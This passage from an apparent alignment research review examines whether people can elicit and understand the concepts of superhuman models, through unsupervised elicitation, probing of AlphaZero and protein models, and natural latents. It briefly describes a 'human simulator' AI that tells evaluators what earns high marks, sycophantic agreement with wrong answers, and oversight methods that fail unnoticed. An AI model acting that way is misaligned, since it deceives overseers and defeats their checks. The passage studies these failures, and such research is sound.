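In sandwiching, supervisors can lack concepts that the model uses, a gap that is missing when a small model supervises a larger one on yes-or-no labels. Patients may lack doctors' concepts as well as their facts, so a researcher could test whether patients get sound advice from a model that reasons with distinctions they have never learned. The doctors could also judge whether the patients had understood an explanation. However, some people would already have all of these concepts and have written about them at length, so the model would have learned them from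 human text.

### Elicitation without a supervisor

If weak labels teach a model its supervisor's mistakes, developers could try using no labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset itself and then fine-tune it on the result. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

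U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label from its example and all the other labelled examples. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the chosen labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it does not get stuck.

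Suppose the dataset contains the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, along with the reverse of each. Labelling the first two true and their reverses false is consistent, and so is the opposite labelling. A model that learned from human text assigns a higher probability to the first, so its idea of harmlessness supplies the labels that a human would otherwise provide.

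Using labels that Meta's Llama 3.1 models produced themselves, Wen and colleagues got 77.0 percent accuracy at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1 percent after training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 percent. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the model reached 68.0 percent with its own labels and 65.5 percent with labels from human annotators. The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they removed the labels from the files and ran everything again. A co-author also reproduced the findings with separate code. The researchers could not check whether the benchmarks had appeared in Llama's pretraining data.

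The researchers also used the method to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. Another AI model scored it, on average, as highly as a version trained with production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

The researchers included a task that models clearly do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which was more likely to be the man's. People were right about 60 percent of the time. The model reached 79.7 percent with its own labels and 80.5 percent with correct ones, so it showed nearly all of its ability without any human guidance. The researchers could score the answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

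The model's answer was superhuman, but everyone involved understood the question, and the correct answer was already recorded. The model may well have relied on patterns of style that no linguist has named, but nobody looked for them, so the experiment does not show whether people could understand them.

### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which their method had to fail. They built pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and they always counted that one as better, as somebody who loves poems about the sun would. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance.

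"Mentions the sun" is a very familiar concept. The researchers could state it in three words, and Llama could presumably have sorted the poems by it perfectly if asked to. But the concept was not salient. Neither the request for the better poem nor anything else in the data pointed to the sun, so the model had no way to learn of this private preference.

The difficulty is reversed for a concept that people lack. The model may use the concept all the time and find it extremely salient, while no person can name it or label an example of it. One extra sentence in the prompt would probably have fixed the poem task, but nobody could write such a sentence for an untranslatable concept. Failure on the poems is therefore evidence about choosing among concepts that the supervisor and the model share, not about whether models have concepts beyond ours.

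However, the result exposes a danger for elicitation. A method without labels finds whichever distinction is most coherent to the model, which may not be the one the overseer wants. Wen and colleagues noticed the failure because they knew which poems contained the word.

### Three harder kinds of dataset

The standard tasks may have been easier than real uses would be. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier test datasets often had equal numbers of true and false examples, only questions that the model could answer, and no feature more salient than truth. They built datasets without these advantages.

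They tested several ways of getting truth scores from Llama models. Some methods prompt the model, and one of these feeds the model's earlier answers back as examples. Others look for a truth direction in the activations. Contrast-consistent search, for example, fits a probe that gives a statement and its denial confident, opposite scores. A third approach, easy-to-hard generalization, trains a probe on labelled examples of an easy task (here, which of two numbers is larger) and applies it to a hard one. They did not run internal coherence maximization, but they cite evidence that the prompting method that reuses earlier answers labels about as accurately with much less computation. They also left out weak-to-strong methods and any method that fine-tunes the model.

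**Salient features other than truth.** In one dataset, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, perhaps because these features are less salient to the model. Another dataset contained political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except one that combined many probes matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexually explicit content, even when the prompt asked about the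 latter.

The character's opinion is the feature most relevant to the elicitation problem, because a method that follows it behaves like a human simulator. Here the opinion was unrelated to the truth, so the damage from following it was easier to measure than in real data, where people are usually right.

**Unbalanced training data.** An overseer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples to train on. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, and varied the share of safe ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalization exceeded 0.75, scoring 0.87 with the larger Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one. It avoided the problem only because it never uses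 those examples. Results in mathematics were less regular. Some probes did as well as before, or better, when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right.

The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments. They wanted methods to give the value judgments middling scores, since these have no definite answer. They then measured what share of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50 percent means a method is as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no method without access to the true labels reached a share of 60 percent.

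This last result resembles what might happen if a human concept corresponded to nothing in a system's ontology. The overseer would want to know that the question has no answer, but these methods would probably return a confident one. The resemblance is limited because people understand political claims but disagree about them.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, pooling many probes and combining unlabelled data with an easy labelled task. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use. For example, developers might use an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The developers would have no labelled cases to test it on and would take reassurance from good scores on mathematics benchmarks, so they might not discover the method's weakness until it failed catastrophically.

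### Telling the model who is grading

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, whose approach depends on the model's idea of an ideal evaluator, reports two small experiments. In the first, a Llama model learned from politically slanted answers, each labelled with the slant of its editor. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. An automated grader judged 64.8 percent of the model's answers even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without labels and 49.4 percent with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0 percent before training on slanted answers, so the method recovered a bit less than half of the drop. The grader came from the same model family as the system that wrote the training answers, and the paper treats the figures as indicative only.

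In the second experiment, a model checked people's answers to one-digit additions. When the person was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s was a suggestibility level given as a label in the prompt. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used a label of zero. On average, the model wrongly agreed in 21.6 percent of cases, compared with 47.9 percent without labels. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three.

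These results suggest that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a better evaluator than any it was trained under. But in the addition task, contradicting a wrong answer already earned a higher reward whenever s was below 1, so the model had seen evaluators who rewarded the truth. Developers would have no such evaluator for questions that no person can judge. The model also had the concepts of even-handedness and correct addition long before the experiment began.

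### What each experiment leaves untested

In the table, "cross-ontology elicitation" means the part of the elicitation assumption that concerns systems whose concepts differ from ours.

| Experiment | Who lacks what | Who can score it | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong on text, chess and preferences (Burns and colleagues) | A small model lacks the student's skill | Researchers, from existing labels | Interpretability; cross-ontology elicitation |
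| AlexNet supervising DINO (Burns and colleagues) | AlexNet lacks the student's accuracy on images | Researchers, from existing labels | Interpretability; elicitation of anything but visible categories |
| Students from successive stages of pretraining (Yao and colleagues) | A small model lacks skill; early students lack a usable form of the concept | Researchers, from existing labels | Interpretability; cross-ontology elicitation |
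| Sandwiching | Non-experts lack facts and sometimes concepts | Experts | Interpretability of concepts that no expert has; cross-ontology elicitation |
| Unsupervised elicitation on standard tasks (Wen and colleagues) | The model lacks outside labels | Researchers, from existing labels | Interpretability; cross-ontology elicitation |
| Author gender (Wen and colleagues) | People lack the model's skill | Researchers, from the bloggers' own reports | Interpretability; cross-ontology elicitation |
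| Poems about the sun (Wen and colleagues) | The model lacks any hint of which familiar concept is wanted | Anyone who can find the word "sun" | Interpretability; cross-ontology elicitation |
| Three harder kinds of dataset (Canavan and colleagues) | The methods lack labels for the hard task and warning of its pitfalls | Researchers, from labels they withheld | Interpretability; cross-ontology elicitation, except by analogy in the questions without an answer |
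| Labels that describe the evaluator (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*) | The training feedback lacks neutrality or strictness | An automated grader; anyone who can add | Interpretability; cross-ontology elicitation |

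## What chess and biology models show about concepts not taken from humans

Nearly all the models in those experiments learned from human text, so they may have copied most of their concepts from us. A chess program that taught itself to play could not have copied its concepts from us, and neither could a network trained on natural protein sequences. Researchers have found many human concepts in both, along with much that they can't yet explain.

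### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero is close to a pure case of outcome training because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the search results become new training data for the network.

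McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether probes could find human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" gives a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with formulas for king safety, threats and other features. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

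For each concept, they trained separate probes at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. A layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty pushed each probe to use only a small share of them. They scored the numerical concepts on new positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw input, on the untrained network, and on random numbers in place of a concept.

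Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network. After 64,000 of the million training steps, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer. Probes also accurately predicted whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate. They did worse on Stockfish's general measure of threats and worst on concepts about pawns, with accuracy on a few of these staying near zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on large probes may partly explain the poor results for pawns, because there are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

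In the journal version, also called *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report a second kind of match with human knowledge. They predicted the network's forecast of a game's result using only the difference between the two players in the number of each type of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn from books.

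These results support the first part of the elicitation assumption. For many chess concepts, a function from the network's variables to the human concept exists and is even linear, although AlphaZero had no human games to learn from. But chess makes this unusually easy, because the network receives the complete position and each of these concepts is a function of the position. The input therefore always contains the answer, and the probes measure how easy the network's processing makes it to read. In the SmartVault, by contrast, a predictor could lose track of the diamond once a screen went up.

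AlphaZero also started with some human categories. Its input has separate channels for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, so its designers supplied the division of the board into pieces. McGrath and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the network used the information the probes had detected.

### Where the match breaks down

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In 12 of them the probe rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches deeper in the middle of an exchange, so its formula doesn't have to account for the coming recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network presumably does have to account for it.

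The network's nearest equivalent to "score" therefore matches Stockfish's score on most positions and differs systematically on a few. This is a small, real example of the problem with the reporter that put the edge of the vault at 20 metres. The researchers could find the differences because they could calculate Stockfish's score for every position and compare it with the network's.

The match also weakens in the deeper layers. Probes for threats, the difference in piece counts and imbalance (another Stockfish measure) were most accurate at an early layer and much less accurate in later ones. Either the network uses this information and then discards it, or it stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. During training, the match with Stockfish's "threats" also improves at first but eventually declines as AlphaZero gets stronger.

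McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using any human concepts. They could interpret some of these patterns, but most of those in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move, remain unexplained. They conclude that their list of concepts covers only the earlier layers.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025, Creative AI Track), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a similar decline in a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 (of 18) for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (knights anchored by pawns deep in the opponent's territory). Accuracy was about 70 to 85 percent in the early layers but typically 50 to 65 percent by layer 15,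 where guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. They conclude that AI systems become "increasingly alien" as they optimise for performance.

The figures show human concepts becoming harder to read in the deeper layers, but nobody has shown that other concepts took their place. The last layers have to produce a move, and the network may not need to keep information about a knight outpost once it has used it. Lomasov and colleagues also studied only one finished network, so they compared deep layers with shallow ones, not strong players with weak ones. They don't describe the games it was trained on, so the concepts in its early layers may have come from people.

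They also ran a test with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept, and the researchers applied probes trained on ordinary chess. With one type of probe, accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. With another, accuracy on control of the centre barely changed, from 70.6 to 69.2 percent. The paper describes a drop of 10 to 20 percent, but accuracy fell by 10 percentage points or more in only four of its 18 comparisons, and by less than 12 in all of them. The researchers take the drop as evidence that the network memorises patterns instead of grasping principles. The drop could also come from the probes, since a classifier trained on one kind of position often does worse on another.

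### Searching for chess concepts that people lack

If AlphaZero has concepts of its own, the unexplained later layers are a sensible place to look. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for extracting such concepts so that people could learn them. In a fuller journal account, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write M for what machines know and H for what humans know. They search for members of M − H, roughly the set C_M ∖ C_H introduced earlier. M − H includes new connections between familiar concepts as well as entirely new concepts.

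To choose layers, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. They take the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones.

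They then collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, the later one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. A concept that matters in such a position is probably one that AlphaZero learned late. For each position, the search gives a preferred line of play and some weaker alternatives. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a weaker one. The concept is the vector v that solves

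minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high as the weaker one along v at every step. A vector of zeros also meets these constraints, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a margin between the two scores. If a good plan works by avoiding something, the inequality reverses. Weaker lines that branch off later in the game add constraints, which make v less likely to mix several concepts.

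This calculation uses no human labels. The post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the AlphaZero work with Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods of this kind should keep working on superhuman systems. The search itself might keep working, but it produces many unnamed vectors. Many of these represent concepts people already have or apply to only a single position, so someone has to decide which ones are worth showing to a grandmaster.

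### Filtering by teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues first asked whether another AI could learn each concept. They gathered prototypes, which are other positions where the same v satisfies the constraints. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

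Students that learned from the prototypes improved much more than students that learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers extracted a set of basis vectors from the activations for human games and another from the activations for AlphaZero's games. They approximated each concept vector with k vectors from each set and compared the errors:

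novelty(v, k) = error with human basis − error with AlphaZero basis.

The second filter kept a concept only if this value was positive for every k tested, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 both.

A high novelty score means that a concept fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from grandmasters' games. A grandmaster might still have been able to describe the concept, since players may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game against a human. Schut and colleagues say that novelty to humans is partly subjective, and they chose this measure because it is easier to quantify.

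### Four grandmasters

The participants were four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and tried to find AlphaZero's move. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

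| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

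That is an average of 0.85 more puzzles solved per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 and call the result statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, those totals imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with seven using the published figure. Schut and colleagues may have calculated the standard error differently, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

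A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas some of the AI students trained on random positions for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the grandmasters learned these particular concepts or just got used to the kind of moves AlphaZero plays. A player who has seen a dozen strange solutions will look for a strange move in the next puzzle. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it less likely with players who constantly search for unobvious ideas. They could test it by giving some players AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concepts in the final round.

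One of the published puzzles illustrates what the players were asked to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first sends the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour draws the pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king and makes possible a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 in total, and carries on developing with the better game.

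Strong players know every idea in this plan. They provoke weaknesses, sometimes sacrifice material, and know that an exposed king is a liability. The plan is new because it combines these ideas in a position where doing so goes against human principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's play differs from ours largely because people have fixed habits about which concepts apply where. These concepts are unfamiliar at most, and fairly similar to familiar ones.

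Nobody has fully put this concept into words. Schut and colleagues describe it but warn that their description may miss some of its depth, and say it isn't immediately clear what its puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied it still improved from none of four puzzles to two of four. People may therefore be able to learn some machine concepts from examples before anyone can explain them. That would support the interpretability assumption, but the study measured only how often the players agreed with AlphaZero, not whether they could tell when it was wrong.

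### What a search for teachable concepts cannot find

The study shows that people can probably learn some concepts from a superhuman system. It can't show that people could learn all the important ones, because the researchers looked only for concepts that seemed learnable. They even defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to another agent, who then uses it to solve a new task. If AlphaZero relied on something that no student could learn, the first filter would have removed it.

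The 97.6 percent also does not measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that can't be taught, because many of the discarded vectors were probably noise or fitted only one position. The paper also attributes the figure to its rule for selecting a student, so some concepts may have been discarded before any student had tried to learn them.

A concept that can be taught to an AI may still be impossible to teach to a person. The student was an earlier version of the same network, with the same architecture and the same kind of activations. It might easily learn a distinction that depends on hundreds of details of the board, which no human could keep in mind. Such a concept would pass both filters, but the grandmasters would fail to learn it. Performance got worse on two of the 13 concepts and did not change on three, but with four puzzles each, we can't tell whether the concept was too hard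 or the player was just playing poorly that day.

A search for untranslatable concepts would need to keep the vectors this method discards. Researchers could look for vectors whose deletion makes AlphaZero play worse, whether or not a student can learn them, and then try to teach a random sample to strong players. If the players repeatedly failed to learn a concept despite good teaching and plenty of time, that would be evidence that people can't readily learn it.

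### Features in a protein model

Protein models learn from data that evolution produced. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of its six layers, expanding each layer's 320 neurons into roughly 10,000 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists record what parts of proteins do.

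One feature activates on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It never activates outside these domains, but it covers only 1.1 percent of their amino acids. To avoid underrating such features, Simon and Zou counted a whole region as found if a feature activated on any part of it. They counted a match when F1, a score that combines accuracy with completeness, exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

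By this standard, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the original neurons matched a concept, and they covered 15 concepts. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched a biological concept, though hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid. The shuffled control is essential because even a network that has learned nothing can produce features with clear labels.

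Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20 percent of the features. The rest may still match concepts humans have, because the database is incomplete and the 433 concepts cover only a small part of biology. Many features are also more specific than the official categories. Three of them respond to slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, a family of enzymes. One cluster had no Swiss-Prot label, but the researchers recognised its proteins as glycosyltransferases, another known family.

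Simon and Zou used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe the unlabelled features. They showed it 40 proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with their Swiss-Prot entries, and asked what the feature responds to. To test the descriptions, they had Claude predict activations from them and compared the predictions with the real values for 1,200 features. But Claude learned biology from human writing, so it may still give a familiar label to an unfamiliar feature.

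The features also point to annotations that seem to be missing from the database and to what Simon and Zou call "potentially new protein motifs", which are short patterns that recur across proteins. Biologists would need to test these proposals, because a feature that fires consistently on a pattern doesn't show that the pattern does anything in a cell. Laboratory work could settle whether it does, much as a chess game settles whether a sacrifice was sound.

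### From chess and proteins to general systems

AlphaZero learned human chess concepts without human examples, so a self-taught system need not be completely opaque. But these concepts, such as material, mobility and king safety, are useful for winning at chess. People developed them because they wanted to win, and AlphaZero's training also rewarded winning. A system trained on outcomes will probably share our concepts where its task and ours require the same distinctions.

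An overseer's most important questions may concern things that needn't affect a system's score, such as whether someone gave informed consent or whether people could still reverse a decision. In chess, Schut and colleagues point out that human players exploit an opponent's limited time and energy, while AlphaZero trains only to play optimally. Its training therefore doesn't reward representing the human concept of "a position that would trouble a tired opponent". A probe for that concept might do little better on AlphaZero's activations than on the board itself. None of these studies tried such a probe, which would be a closer test of the elicitation assumption than another probe for material.

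In chess and biology, researchers can also test a concept in a game or an experiment, but many of an overseer's questions can't be tested this way. Grandmasters could take their time studying AlphaZero's strange ideas, and they risked nothing worse than losing a game.

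## Whether concepts come closer to human ones or move away as capability grows

AlphaZero found many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, but nobody can check whether a general system that far exceeds us would also find human concepts. Researchers can still look at whether models' concepts become more like ours as the models improve. If so, overseers might hope for this trend to continue some way past the human level. They have less reason to hope for that if the resemblance is already fading.

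The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that very different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at roughly the same ones. Its best-known proponent is the alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some everyday evidence. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out most of the likely meanings before they heard it. But the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make exactly the same predictions while describing different inner workings, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when agreement on predictions guarantees that concepts will translate.

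### When two agents' concepts must translate

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both observe X₁ and X₂, which might be two distant parts of a scene or the same place at two times. Each explains these observations with a latent, a variable that belongs to the model and that nobody observes directly. Call the latents Λ_A and Λ_B. There are three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
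- **Mediation.** In each model, the latent explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Given the latent, they are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Alice could work out her latent from either observation alone, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. We can determine it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no further information about another portion some distance away.

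If Λ_A is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever latent Λ_B Bob uses, provided that his model meets the first two conditions. Once the value of Λ_B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but each still determines Λ_A. A quantity that can be computed from either of two independent variables must be constant, so Λ_B determines Λ_A. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

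The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities usually match unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

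The SmartVault example shows how an average can hide a rare case. Let X₁ be today's footage and X₂ the report of a guard who opens the vault tonight, and let Alice's latent be whether the diamond is in the vault. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the footage leaves less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about the diamond on average, because hidden screens are rare. Alice's latent is therefore an almost perfect natural latent. But Bob may use the footage as his latent, and then nothing in his model distinguishes a hidden screen from an ordinary day. The guarantee allows this, even though a hidden screen is the one case the owners care about.

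The theorem also applies with the machine as Alice and people as Bob. If the machine's concept is a natural latent, people could in principle compute it from concepts they already have. That would support the interpretability assumption, but it requires people to make the same predictions as the machine about X₁ and X₂. They don't in the invented example of floor, power and lock, because no engineer had noticed the pattern. Wentworth and Lorell allow the two agents to disagree about other observations, so the theorem can still cover ordinary objects, but it is least likely to cover things that a superhuman system predicts and people don't.

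Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common value and are independent given that value. Nobody has shown that consent, or human control over a system, meets this condition even approximately.

### A mind that models quantum fields

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a function exists. The function might be far too long for anyone to find or use.

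In a reply to a reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) describes an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model includes people as patterns in the fields, and it can predict what they will do. But its reasoning never uses "person" or "promise", and an instruction in its own terms would have to be specified as a configuration of fields. The temperature of a gas would still be a function of the AI's variables, so this AI is compatible with the theorem on natural latents. Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build it, but uses it to show that a system could be highly capable, and good at dealing with people, without using human concepts at all.

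The post describes where Wentworth thinks he and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree. As Wentworth reads him, Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI ontologies to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters. In Wentworth's scenario based on this view, the ontologies become more alien as the systems become more powerful. Interpretability would then find only rough correlations that break down in new situations, and instructions would fail because the system cannot faithfully represent what the words mean. Wentworth puts perhaps 10 to 20 percent weight on this view.

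The reader objected that such an AI could surely still answer in our terms, much as a physicist who knows relativity can solve a school mechanics problem. Wentworth, arguing a position he doesn't hold, replied that it wouldn't need to. To pass an exam, it could simulate the examiner and give whatever answer leads to a high mark. This is the human simulator again, and here it needs very good physics but no human concepts.

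Another commenter said that would matter when no person is present to approve or disapprove. While someone is present, the AI can predict that person's reaction. Otherwise it has to rely on a stand-in for human approval that it formed during training, and a stand-in built from fields might match a person's judgment on every training case but few others. A sceptic replied that an AI trained to predict human writing would have had a great deal of practice at inferring human opinions from the fields. Neither could settle the question, because the answer depends on how the AI generalises.

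A different objection is that an AI that shared none of our concepts could not understand our books. It would have to rebuild science through its own experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. This seems a good argument against a total mismatch, though it has less force against a partial one, in which the AI shares our concept of an electron but not our concept of consent.

One reply under the post predicts roughly that pattern. Another commenter attributes the reply to Yudkowsky. The writer would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. "Easy to understand" is an example, because ease depends on the thinker's effort, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. The writer also considers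 human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that any system that predicts people well will represent their values, because values explain behaviour. Similarly, a teacher can better predict students' mistakes if she knows the right answer. The argument is plausible for systems that deal with people a lot. But if the graded view is even partly right, an average trend could mislead an overseer, since a system's concepts of physical objects might move closer to human ones while the concepts the overseer needs move further away.

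### Whether AI has to pass through human concepts

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems will become easier to interpret as they start to use human concepts. He thinks sufficiently intelligent systems will probably later find better concepts that are alien to us.

One critic replied that this treats concepts as points on a single line from worse to better, so that AI must pass through ours as it improves. If concepts can vary in many ways, a system could predict the world as well as we do with a different set. There might be many groupings as useful as "tree" that people cannot form, and we would not know about them.

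Shah and others answered that the world largely determines which concepts are useful. Even aliens would notice trees if they paid attention to the Earth, and an AI that has to deal with people would need something like "betrayal". They also had evidence from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks contain familiar detectors for edges, curves and colours, but their higher-level concepts are strange. Shah's side considers these strange concepts simply bad, because they work for a narrow task but are useless elsewhere.

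The critic proposed comparing networks with young children to check whether the networks' concepts are merely crude. If they are, children should have similarly crude concepts and make similar mistakes. If networks and children are about equally skilled but make different mistakes, more than one set of concepts is available at that level, and probably at the adult level too. This is a better test than asking whether a network's features look familiar, because it compares two learners of similar ability, but it would still provide little evidence about concepts above the human level.

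### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a more detailed path that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah sketched. Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's views. The sketch plots how interpretable models are against how strong they are. The curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. It then falls, because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As capacity grows, the concepts become clearer and the curve rises again. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He conjectured that the curve falls again around human level, as models move to "crisp but now quite alien concepts".

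Hubinger thinks interpretability may fall at the end only because the overseer is an unaided human. If AI assistance made the overseer more capable along with the model, interpretability might keep rising or level off. That is possible, but the assistant would have to explain the alien concepts to the person, or the person would have to trust its verdict. Explaining the concepts requires the interpretability assumption to hold for the assistant, and trusting its verdict requires the elicitation assumption to hold for it.

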